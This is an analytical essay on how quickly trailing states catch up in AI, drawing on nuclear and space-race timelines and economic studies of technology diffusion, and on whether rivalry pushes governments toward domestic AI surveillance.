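# The AI Race Between States: How Fast Trailing Countries Catch Up, and Whether Competition Leads States to Use AI Against Their Own People

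## The two questions: how long a lead lasts, and what it does at home

The United States and China produce the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the world, and officials in both countries treat their relative standing as a matter of national power. This rivalry raises the question of how long a trailing country takes to match what the leader already has. It also raises the question of whether competition makes a leading government more likely to use AI on its own population, through surveillance, policing, censorship, propaganda or force.

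Most writers address only one of these two questions. The questions are linked by the claim that a government that expects a rival to catch up soon may accept measures at home that it would otherwise refuse. A ten-year lead leaves time for courts, legislatures and audits, but when the lead is six months, a security ministry can say that the country can't wait for them.

There is already public evidence for a related claim, that competition leads governments to loosen rules on AI companies. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects American examples: President Trump rescinded safety-reporting rules for AI companies and then issued an action plan titled "Winning the Race", and lobbyists cited China when they asked Congress to bar US states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, raises the same worry from the other side of the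 debate. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that the United States should be well ahead, partly because governments in a close race might avoid regulating AI for fear of falling behind. But evidence that competition leads states to deregulate AI companies is not evidence that it leads them to use AI against their own citizens.

### Timing a lead

The leader is the state with the most capable AI at a given time, and a trailing state is one that is behind and trying to catch up. A trailing state can still be ahead of others, as China is behind the United States but ahead of most other countries. The frontier is the most capable models at a given time. A state's level here means the capability of its best model, whichever firm built it.

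People measure the distance between two states in AI in at least three ways, and much confusion comes from switching between them. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the two states' best models, in points on some scale. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the trailing state's current level. The catch-up time is how long the trailing state needs to reach the leader's current level.

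Suppose two invented countries, Arden and Belmar, test their best AI models, and Arden's scores 100 while Belmar's scores 88. Arden passed 88 six months ago and has gained 2 points a month since. The capability gap is 12 points and the calendar lag is six months. The catch-up time could be almost anything, because it depends on what both countries do next.

| What happens from today | Belmar's pace | Months until Belmar scores 100 |
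|---|---|---|
| Belmar obtains many more chips | 3 points a month | 4 |
| Belmar matches Arden's recent pace | 2 points a month | 6 |
| Belmar loses access to foreign chips | 1 point a month | 12 |
| Arden stops, and Belmar has less and less to copy | 2 points a month at first, falling to 0.5 | about 11 |

Oddly, Belmar can take longer to reach 100 if Arden stops. Suppose Belmar's own research yields only half a point a month, and the other 1.5 points come from diffusion, the spread of a technology or the knowledge behind it from those who have it to those who do not. Each month, Belmar gains an eighth of its current gap with Arden through diffusion. While Arden keeps moving, the gap stays at 12 points, so Belmar keeps gaining two points a month and reaches 100 in six months, when Arden is at 112. If Arden halts, the gap shrinks as Belmar advances, so diffusion adds less each month, and after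 six months Belmar is still about 3.6 points short of 100.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, defines catch-up time as the number of months a leader could stand still and remain ahead. In the baseline, a trailing state six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. If it had the leader's compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models, it would need only 4.4 months, because the leader had less compute when it covered the same ground. The model shows how far the lag and the catch-up time can differ, but these figures are not measurements. Gan took the six months and the 12 months from a forecasting group's judgments and fitted the model to them.

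The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, makes the same distinction between a backward-looking and a forward-looking gap, and describes the forward-looking one as a forecasting exercise. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), 2.7 percent separated the best American and Chinese models this spring. A gap in points needs even more care, because converting it to months requires knowing how fast models' scores rise, and on a scale with a maximum score the last few points may take longer to gain.

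For older technologies, historians have a rougher measure, the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. It shows when a country started using a technology but gives little indication of when the country became good at using it.

How much any of this matters depends partly on whether a lead can end the contest. A lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording, advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination", and doubt that a narrow lead would suffice. An AI at level 30 on some scale of capability might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. The significance of a lag in months therefore depends on how many levels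 AI advances in a month, and that number could be large if AI comes to speed up AI research a great deal. The political scientist James Fearon is even more sceptical. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a state with massive AI-driven economic and military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

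### What counts as use at home

Domestic deployment here means a state's use of AI to watch, sort, persuade, censor or coerce people in its own territory. Xinjiang is a clear case. Security agencies there have combined facial recognition, biometric data collection and surveillance of communications, and Anthropic describes the record of AI-enabled repression there as extensive. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025) describes the same kind of use across China's wider system of state control.

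Software that reads X-rays in a public hospital falls clearly outside the definition, even though the state pays for it and holds the data. Most of the uses that China's national AI programmes promote in healthcare, education and drug discovery, which Kyle Chan listed in written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, also fall outside it. Without this exclusion, any government that modernised its clinics with AI would appear to be using it against its own people.

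In a harder case, an interior ministry buys a face-matching system to check travellers at a land border against a list of suspected foreign agents. Three years later, the police in the capital run photographs of a demonstration through it. Domestic deployment begins on the day the police first run a search on residents, not at the purchase, even though the vendor, software and contract are the same.

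Classifying by use is harder than classifying by purchase, because search logs are harder to find than contracts. But a researcher who counts contracts will date the change three years too early or miss it altogether. The example also shows that the two questions can be hard to separate. The ministry bought the system against an external threat, meaning a real or perceived danger from another state that a government can cite as a reason to act at home. Rivalry explains why the system existed, but it may or may not explain why the police used it on demonstrators.

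### Is there a race worth winning?

Anthropic says democracies must keep a lead in AI, and sets a target of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Its central argument is that authoritarian governments have always needed human enforcers to watch and arrest people, and powerful AI may remove that limit. It therefore thinks it matters a great deal which political system builds the strongest models and sets the norms for their use. The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, adds that China would be more likely to agree to joint safety measures if American capabilities were comfortably ahead.

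Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants the government to restrict, which is a reason to check its facts rather than dismiss them. Its position already answers the second question by assuming that a democracy in the lead would use AI at home with more restraint than an authoritarian state would, and would keep doing so under pressure to stay ahead.

Arbel and Tokson think leads disappear too fast to be worth racing for. Their best example is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and disclosed little about its methods. Competitors learned from the release alone that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese firm DeepSeek had its own reasoning model, R1. Other knowledge spreads through published papers, hiring, theft and distillation, which means training one model on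 the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese firms used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from its models. If knowledge spreads this easily, a leader that speeds up also speeds up its rival.

Arbel and Tokson concede that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that makes the most advanced chips. They attribute this to factories, capital and tacit manufacturing skill, none of which anyone can download.

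The two camps therefore disagree less about the facts than it seems. Anthropic itself lists the leaks and wants them plugged. They disagree about whether an AI lead lies mostly in ideas, which spread, or mostly in chips, which customs officers can sometimes stop. Even a large lead in chips may not be decisive. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, points out that the compute in a single project is what matters. In its scenario, China holds 15 percent of the world's advanced compute and puts 10 percent of the world total into one national project, while the paper puts OpenAI's share at only 5 to 10 percent.

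How long a lead lasts is also separate from how much it is worth. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander observes that every developed country now has electricity and that the balance of power did not change. He also cites stealth bombers, saying that rivals just had slightly worse planes, which could be true even if the lead lasted decades. He makes an exception for technologies with a sharp threshold, such as nuclear weapons, where a country either has the bomb or has nothing comparable. He thinks AI would be another exception only if a model began improving itself explosively.

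Some doubt that "race" describes the competition at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a state is racing only if the wish to get there first drives most of what it does about advanced AI. By that test, they saw no race in July 2025 towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, talent still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight, so anyone could download them. Some of this evidence is now dated. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open-weight releases of their best models, though the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced another open-weight flagship, Kimi K3, that July. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers are aiming for a general-purpose technology for industry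 and services rather than AGI, a reason that depends less on the date.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "race". Even Anthropic grants that it wrongly suggests a finish line, and the contributors to Kreps and colleagues' volume don't share a definition of it. For the second question, it may not matter much who is right. Karl Mueller, one of those contributors, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever the technology can actually do. The same should hold for domestic policy, because a government that believes it is in a race, or finds it useful to say so, can act on that claim even if there is no race.

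### What would count as evidence

To measure a lag in calendar time, an analyst picks a scale, finds when the leader first reached the trailing state's present score, and counts the months since then. Scores jump when new models arrive, so the result is usually a range. The choice of scale can affect the result more than anything else. For example, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind on an index that leans towards everyday agent and coding tasks, and about five months behind on one that accounts for the difficulty of each test.

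Nobody can observe how long a trailing state takes to catch up until it has done so. Until then, forecasters have to make assumptions about compute and diffusion, or rely on evidence from earlier technologies or from firms. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that AI developers tended to improve most in the categories where they had trailed their strongest rival. This is encouraging for trailing states, but firms in one country can hire each other's staff and buy the same chips, so the finding applies to states only by analogy.

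The second question is harder because it requires a comparison with what the state would have done without a rival. Suppose that 40 of Arden's cities ran face recognition on street cameras before Belmar's models began to catch up, and 60 did afterwards. Competition might explain some of that increase, but cameras also got cheaper and the software got better over the same years. If a similar country with no serious rival went from 40 cities to 55, only five of Arden's twenty extra cities could be attributed to rivalry, and even that assumes both countries would have added the same number of cities if Arden had had no rival.

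Domestic motives also make it hard to isolate the effect of competition. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces the Chinese Communist Party's idea of "managing society" to the protests of 1989 and the collapse of the Soviet Union, well before anyone spoke of an AI race with the United States. Even a large Chinese surveillance programme is therefore weak evidence of the effects of competition. Speeches don't help much either, because an official who cites a foreign rival reveals only which justification he thought would work, and he might have wanted the surveillance anyway.

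Better evidence would come from cases where the external threat rose or fell for reasons unrelated to unrest at home, with records of how the state treated its own people before and after. The AI race has so far had one leader and one close rival over a few years, which is too little evidence, so some must come from past wars and rivalries. The timing of changes would also help. If fear of losing leads states to use AI against their own people, controls should tighten when a state is falling behind or about to be caught. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that China does the opposite, turning to economic growth when it feels technologically vulnerable and reasserting ideological control when it feels strong.

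## How long rivals took to match nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites

Forecasters often estimate how long a lead in AI will last by looking at how long rivals took to match earlier technologies. They list technologies that rival states thought strategically important, called a reference class, and count the years between the leader's first success with each one and each follower's. If most of these adoption lags were between one and five years, they start with that range for AI and adjust it for the ways AI differs from the earlier technologies.

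The best-known list of such gaps in writing about AI is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). It covers six technologies and ten countries, and estimates how far the nearest follower trailed the leader in each technology. The technologies include intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can hit targets on another continent, and missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which carry several warheads that can each go to a different target.

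| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Bostrom's gap, in months | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 | UK, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 | UK, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
| ICBM | 1959 | 1960 | 4 | UK, 1968 |
| MIRV | 1970 | 1975 | 60 | UK, 1979 |

The median lag is 20 months and the average is about 26. Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. He wanted to know whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so he compared these lags with the possible length of a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second starts, but if it lasts decades, several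 projects will go through it at the same time. For lengths in between, the outcome depends a lot on whether progress speeds up towards the end. Bostrom gives the example of a project with a six-month lead in a year-long takeoff, where nine months of slower progress are followed by three of explosive progress. The leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the explosive phase.

"A few months to a few years" is a fair summary of the six gaps, but they are weaker evidence than they appear because all six come from one rivalry, between the United States and the Soviet Union. The shortest gaps are also between programmes that were already running at the same time. The first American satellite went up four months after Sputnik, but American engineers had been working on satellites for years. Such gaps give little idea of how long a state needs when it starts from well behind. For example,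 the third country to launch a human into space did so 42 years after the first.

### Which date to count

The gaps between the two superpowers depend on what counts as a first success. Bostrom dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, a year after the American one, but gives the gap as 36 months. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the Soviet test of 1953 used fusion but got most of its power from fission, and the first "true" Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955. Bostrom's 36-month gap fits the 1955 test. Counting the 1953 test instead shortens the gap to nine months.

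Which country led in missiles depends on the date used. Bostrom's years roughly match when each side's ICBMs entered service, which puts the United States slightly ahead. But the Soviet Union made its first successful ICBM flight in August 1957, 15 months before the United States did in November 1958. The one-month gap in human spaceflight also depends on the milestone chosen, because Alan Shepard's flight in May 1961 did not reach orbit. John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth in February 1962, ten months after Yuri Gagarin did.

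The time a country took also depends on the starting date chosen. The political scientist Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), counts from the year in which a government decided to pursue the bomb. The table below lists his start dates beside Ord's test dates.

| Country | First fission test | Years after US test | Start of own programme | Years from start to test | First fusion test | Years after US test |
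|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1945 | 4 | 1953 or 1955 | 1 or 3 |
| UK | 1952 | 7 | 1946 | 6 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1954 | 6 | 1968 | 16 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1955 | 9 | 1967 | 15 |

France tested a bomb eight years after Britain, but each country took six years once it had decided to build one. Most of France's 15-year lag behind the United States passed before it had a weapons programme. An analyst forecasting how fast a rival will catch up when it is already working hard, as China is in AI, should leave those years out, because they reflect French priorities rather than the difficulty of the task.

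Countries don't seem to catch up at a fixed speed. China tested its first fission bomb four years after France, but tested its first fusion bomb a year before France did. China took three years to go from its first fission test to its first fusion test, while the United States took seven and France took eight.

Start dates are also hard to determine, because governments rarely go from no effort to full effort at once. The Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme from 1939, gave it much lower priority after Germany invaded in 1941, and revived it in 1943 with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Hymans counts from 1945. The Soviet Union therefore took four, six or ten years to build a bomb, depending on how much effort counts as a programme.

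### Why the Soviet Union needed only four years

The Soviet case gets the most attention in arguments about AI because the Soviet Union was a determined superpower and the United States tried hard to keep its nuclear secrets. Soviet intelligence obtained many of them anyway. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, who headed the Soviet nuclear programme, noted that the latest batch of intelligence documents he had reviewed came to about 3,000 pages.

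Some of this material corrected a serious mistake in Soviet reactor design. A nuclear reactor needs a moderator, a material such as graphite that slows neutrons down so that they split more uranium atoms. Soviet physicists had considered only mixing uranium evenly into the moderator, and in 1940 they worked out that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, which was extremely hard to make. In 1943, spies reported that the Americans and British were designing reactors that ran on natural uranium. The Soviet physicists reconsidered and almost immediately realized that they could use natural uranium if they spaced lumps of it in a lattice. The same year, they learned that a reactor would produce plutonium and that plutonium could fuel a bomb.

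Ord reports that historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years. On that estimate, they would have needed five or six years without spies, which is close to what Britain needed. Nobody can check the estimate, though, because it concerns a history that didn't happen.

Britain's experience suggests that knowledge was not the main obstacle to building a bomb. British scientists were ahead of the Americans in theory for part of the war, and told them that a uranium bomb had to use fast neutrons, which the American programme had missed for two years. Some of these scientists then worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. Yet Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union did.

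The timing of the leaks suggests that the Soviet Union needed more than a design to build a bomb quickly. In October 1945, three months after the first American test, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a very detailed account of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet test came almost four years later. Producing the material for a bomb required factories, which had taken most of the American money. Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made the uranium and plutonium, accounted for 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget, while Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, accounted for 4 percent. The Soviets were also short of uranium, partly because the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, thought that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first Soviet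 plutonium reactor by about a year.

Another advantage was knowing that a bomb was possible. During the war, no government could be sure whether a bomb would take years or decades, or how much it would cost. British scientists estimated in 1941 that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than 40 times that. Ord compares a government at that point to a bidder in an auction where every bidder pays and a bid that is too low buys nothing. Hiroshima removed much of that risk, and the Soviet government expanded its programme immediately afterwards.

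The expansion mattered because priority and money had also been decisive for the leader, the United States, which spent about $15 million on its programme in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. At first, a badly run committee oversaw the work, and its head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. The physics later improved, but the larger change was that the government decided it wanted a bomb quickly and put capable people in charge.

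Based on the Soviet spying, Ord expects that even if an AI company had the security of Los Alamos, its key ideas would leak within roughly two months to two years, leaving rivals only just behind. The Soviet record supports his claim that ideas leak quickly better than his claim that rivals would be close behind, since the ideas reached the Soviets in months but the bomb took them years. Ord grants that only the Soviets spied this successfully, and that they could recruit people who believed in communism. Whether leaked ideas would be enough for rivals to catch up in AI depends on how much of a lead lies in ideas and how much in chips, on which Anthropic disagrees with Arbel and Tokson.

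### What forecasters expected

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) badly overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb. In July 1948, it thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, less than 14 months after an estimate that had implied a wait of about five years. The agency had no earlier cases to guide its estimate, because no country had ever matched another's atomic bomb.

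In the late 1950s, American analysts overestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build. The Air Force and the CIA expected it to have several hundred by 1960 or 1961. A new estimate in 1961 put the number at four, when the United States had about 40. The Soviet Union could probably have built many more in those years but chose not to, so even a good estimate of its technical ability would have led to a bad forecast.

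The best-known later error was about Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered large secret nuclear facilities, and many observers concluded that Saddam Hussein had been within months of a bomb. Hymans argues in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) that he was far from having one. Iraq had spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and had produced no highly enriched uranium. The mistaken belief that it had come close to a bomb contributed to the American decision to invade in 2003.

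Academics and weapons experts have expected the bomb to become easier to build. The economist Thomas Schelling predicted in 1976 that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have little difficulty making one. In 2009 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, who had both worked in the American nuclear weapons programme, wrote that a well-industrialised country with enough money and determination could build one in less than three years.

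These cases are famous because the forecasts failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often such forecasts are wrong. They do show that forecasts can err in either direction, since analysts underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build its first bomb and greatly overestimated how many missiles it would soon have.

### Later programmes took longer

Hymans found that later nuclear weapons programmes were slower than earlier ones, even though more of the technical knowledge was public, which suggests that building a bomb is not mainly a matter of such knowledge. He lists 17 countries whose governments launched a dedicated effort to build nuclear weapons, leaving out those that only explored the idea. All seven programmes that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and those took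 about 17 years on average. Six had failed, and Iran's was unresolved after about a quarter of a century.

The figure of 17 years comes from three countries, and North Korea's 29 years account for much of it. Hymans dates its programme from 1980 to 2009, rather than to 2006, because he thinks the 2006 test failed. Without North Korea, the average falls to about 11 years, which is still longer than seven years, but two countries are too few to show a trend. The drop in the success rate, from seven out of seven to three out of ten, is stronger evidence that something changed. Hymans admits that every list of past nuclear programmes is unreliable because governments hide them, but says other researchers' lists show the same pattern.

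Hymans's explanation is how the programmes were managed. In the American, Soviet, British and French programmes, political leaders mostly let scientists and engineers control their own work and make the technical decisions. Hymans thinks strong state institutions make this more likely, because a leader who wants to overrule the engineers meets resistance. Where a ruler governs through personal loyalty and the bureaucracy expects him to interfere, technical staff learn to please him, and he interferes more the more he wants a bomb. Saddam Hussein's scientists were enthusiastic at first, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, but lost their motivation over years of distrust and bullying from above.

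Hymans also considers other explanations. A lack of money doesn't seem to explain the failures, since the countries that failed had higher average incomes when they started than the ones that succeeded. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, may have slowed some programmes, but he points out that its inspections were weak until the early 1990s and the slowdown had begun well before then.

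China is the hardest case for the theory. Mao Zedong's government was extremely disorderly, yet it tested a bomb nine years after starting, three years ahead of its own schedule. Hymans credits Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who put expertise before political loyalty and protected his scientists. He argues that if the project had only kept to schedule, it would have run into the Cultural Revolution, which wrecked China's nuclear submarine programme. His explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a single good manager can apparently make up for bad institutions. A review of the book published by the Carnegie Endowment accepts that the cases illustrate the value of good management, but notes that Hymans is aiming for something much more ambitious, a general theory of how efficient nuclear projects are.

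The slowdown may also have occurred because different countries were trying. The earliest programmes belonged mostly to states with strong science and heavy industry. Many other rich countries could probably have built a bomb but chose not to, so the countries that started after 1970 were on average weaker competitors. Hymans's comparison of developed and developing countries partly reflects this. If the change in countries explains much of the slowdown, the 17-year average is a poor guide to China's prospects in AI, because China has a large research community and already builds models near the frontier.

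### The programmes that never finished

A list of only the countries that succeeded makes catching up look quicker and more certain than it was. Suppose six countries start a programme in the year the leader succeeds, and an analyst looks at them 15 years later.

| Country | Outcome after 15 years | Years spent |
|---|---|---|
| A | Succeeded | 4 |
| B | Succeeded | 7 |
| C | Succeeded | 10 |
| D | Gave up | 9 |
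| E | Gave up | 12 |
| F | Still trying | 15 |

If the analyst counts only A, B and C, followers take seven years on average and all finish within ten. If she counts all six, a country that starts a programme has a 50 percent chance of finishing within ten years and the same chance of finishing within 15. Averaging the last column gives 9.5 years, which is too low because D, E and F spent those years without getting a bomb. If F succeeds in year 20, the average for successful countries rises from seven years to just over ten.

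Bostrom's table gives dates for successes but leaves most other cells blank, and a blank could mean that a country tried and failed or that it never wanted the technology. Hymans's list of 17 is much better because it includes abandoned programmes, such as Libya's, which lasted 33 years. But it includes only dedicated drives to build the bomb, so it leaves out Germany and Japan. According to Ord, all five major powers in the Second World War attempted the bomb, and those two did not come close to building one. If both counted, seven out of nine early programmes would have succeeded instead of seven out of seven.

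Some countries stop because they no longer want the technology, and counting them as failures would make the opposite error of exaggerating how hard it is to develop. The useful cases for an AI forecast are countries that kept trying with serious resources, but it is often hard to tell whether a government gave up because it lost interest or because the programme was going badly.

### A bomb test and a moving frontier

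The nuclear record is easiest to use for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a test worked, though even then the Soviet fusion bomb of 1953 is hard to classify. AI ability is harder to compare because it comes in degrees and two models can be better at different things. Bostrom thought large software projects might be a closer analogy than bombs, but found it hard to give typical lags for them because software is released in stages and competing systems do different jobs.

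The leading country also keeps advancing while others catch up. The Soviet Union's first bomb test, in 1949, matched what the United States had achieved in 1945, but three years later the Americans had a fusion bomb. When China tested a fission bomb in 1964, the United States had had fusion bombs for 12 years. Each of these tests counts as catching up in a table of first tests, which is reasonable for nuclear weapons because even a few crude bombs can deter an attacker. Nobody has identified a level of AI that would give a trailing state the same protection. A model as good as last year's best might be enough for some purposes but nearly worthless for others, such as defending networks against this year's best.

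Ord also points out that the bomb was a weapon governments built in secret during a total war, while companies and open academic research may play a much larger part in AI. Trailing countries could therefore catch up faster, because more people publish and change jobs, or more slowly, because a government can't direct private firms as easily as it could run a wartime project.

To estimate from the nuclear record how quickly a country could catch up in AI, one has to choose a level of AI ability to treat as the equivalent of a first nuclear test. The choice of milestone can greatly change the measured gap. The Soviet Union was nine months behind the United States on the fusion bomb if its 1953 test counts, but three years behind if only its 1955 test does.

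## How quickly civilian technologies spread between firms and countries

The nuclear record contains only a handful of cases. Economists have far more data on civilian technologies such as ships, telephones and computers, which they have tracked across more than a hundred countries and two centuries. But these data cover several different events. A rival firm might learn how a new machine works within a year and sell its own version two years later, while most factories in its country do without such machines for another 30 years. An analyst could use any of these delays as a precedent for AI.

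### How soon rivals know, and how soon they compete

Companies usually can't keep new technology secret from their rivals for long. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to estimate how fast their technology leaked. Rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop something, and they knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Rivals will therefore usually know about a three-year development project for at least half of its duration.

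Using knowledge takes longer than hearing about it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to estimate how long ideas take to enter other people's research. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are probably longer than Mansfield's because a researcher who cites a result has heard of it, built on it and published something.

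The arrival of a competing product is a stricter test of whether a technology has spread than a citation is. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long after commercial launch competitors began to enter the market for 46 major product innovations. The average was almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986.

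The fall is so large that an average over the whole century would be useless for forecasting. The recent figure of 3.4 years measures how long competitors took to enter the market, not how long they took to match the pioneer, since a competitor can enter with a worse product. All this evidence also comes from the American economy, and a Chinese firm may find it harder than an American one to match an American pioneer.

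### When a country starts using a technology

The best-known estimates for countries come from Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average adoption lag of 45 years. In most cases nobody recorded when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew afterwards.

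Their method relies on the fact that use of a technology tends to grow fastest soon after it arrives. In their model, this happens because a country gains a lot from each new version at first, and less from each further version once it has many. After allowing for the country's income, the curve of use therefore starts steep and then flattens. If one country's curve is still steep when another's has flattened, the first country probably started later.

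With the values they assumed for two of the parameters, and leaving out the error term, the equation is:

m = a + y + bt + c[0.3 ln(t − T) − 0.7(y − l)]

Here m is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use, such as the number of telephones, y is the logarithm of the country's total output, and y − l is the logarithm of its output per person. The year is t, and the country adopted the technology in year T. For a given technology, a can differ between countries, but b and c are the same everywhere. Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American data, which they trusted most, and then looked for the values of a and T that best fitted the data for each of the other countries.

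The term with T adds 0.3c/(t − T) to the yearly growth rate, so its effect halves each time the number of years since adoption doubles. Suppose c is 2 and the technology dates from 1890. If this term adds 2 percentage points to Arden's growth rate in 1930, Arden adopted the technology 30 years earlier, in 1900, which is an adoption lag of 10 years. If it adds 6 percentage points in Belmar in the same year, Belmar adopted the technology in 1920, a lag of 30 years.

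The model dates adoption by the steepness of a country's curve, not by how much of the technology is in use. Japan's curve for steam and motor shipping was steeper than Argentina's, so the model dates Japanese adoption to 1901 and Argentine adoption to 1868, even though Japan had more of this shipping relative to what the model would predict from timing alone. It dates adoption to 1813 in the United States and 1959 in Nigeria.

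These dates come from fitted curves, so they are less reliable where the fit is poor. The model fits Japanese shipping poorly, for example, because the Second World War destroyed almost the whole merchant fleet. The 2008 version of the paper, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs and kept the 836 that gave plausible and precise dates. For most of the rest, the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the technology was invented. Some of these implausible dates came from African countries where civil war or decolonisation had disrupted growth, so the remaining sample may leave out some of the slowest cases.

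The average lag in that version was 47 years, but the median was 35 and the standard deviation was 39. Differences between technologies explained 54 percent of the variation, and differences between countries only 18 percent. Much of the variation between technologies reflects a long-run acceleration in adoption. The average lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented, and the trend was about the same before and after 1950. Half of the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet.

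Adoption lags overstate how far countries trail the leader, because the leader also needs time to start using an invention. Subtracting the American lag from other countries' lags gives a better comparison with AI.

| Technology | Invention | Average lag after invention | Average lag behind the US | Japan's lag behind the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 years | 93 years | 88 years |
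| Telephones | 1876 | 54 years | 52 years | 16 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 years | 37 years | 5 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 years | 31 years | 15 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 15 years | 5 years | Japan was 2 years ahead |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 years | 3 years | 2 years |

For recent technologies, more than half of the average lag between invention and adoption was time that the United States also took. The average country adopted personal computers 14 years after their invention, and the United States adopted them after eight.

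Electric cars are an extreme case. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the estimates to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 37 years for electric cars, counting from a General Motors prototype of 1973. The standard deviation across the 21 countries with usable estimates was only one year, so almost all of the lag must have been the wait for electric cars that people wanted to buy, rather than the time the technology took to move between countries.

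Fink and colleagues also found that newer technologies don't always arrive sooner. The average lag was two years for 4G mobile networks, which date from 2009, but 56 years for solar power, which they date from 1954. That is longer than the 51 years for the older telephone. They suggest that infrastructure, scalability and government policy explain why some energy technologies spread more slowly than digital ones. AI could resemble either, because people can use a chatbot on phones they already own, but a country that wants to train its own models needs data centres and power stations.

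### Why arrival and wide use can move in opposite directions

A technology can reach a poor country almost as soon as a rich one and still make little difference there, because few people use it. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that over the last two centuries, adoption lags in poor and rich countries moved closer together, but the gap in how intensively they used each technology grew.

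They extended the earlier method to estimate both how late a country starts using a technology and how intensively it uses it. A late start moves a country's curve to the right. Low intensity of use moves the curve down, so the country stays below the leader even long after it starts. Intensity depends on how many producers use a technology and how much each one uses, both of which can depend on taxes, credit or complementary investments such as roads for cars.

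Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries. They estimated an average adoption lag of 42 years and found that non-Western countries used technologies at 47 percent of the Western intensity. Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times that of the rest in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000, and their model based on these patterns reproduced about three quarters of the increase. Differences in adoption lags mattered most in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity in the twentieth. They do not try to explain why intensity diverged.

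Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by 4 percent a year, and that convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925. This finding and the previous one can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Countries may quickly close much of the gap in their use of a new technology and then stop, leaving a larger gap than for older technologies.

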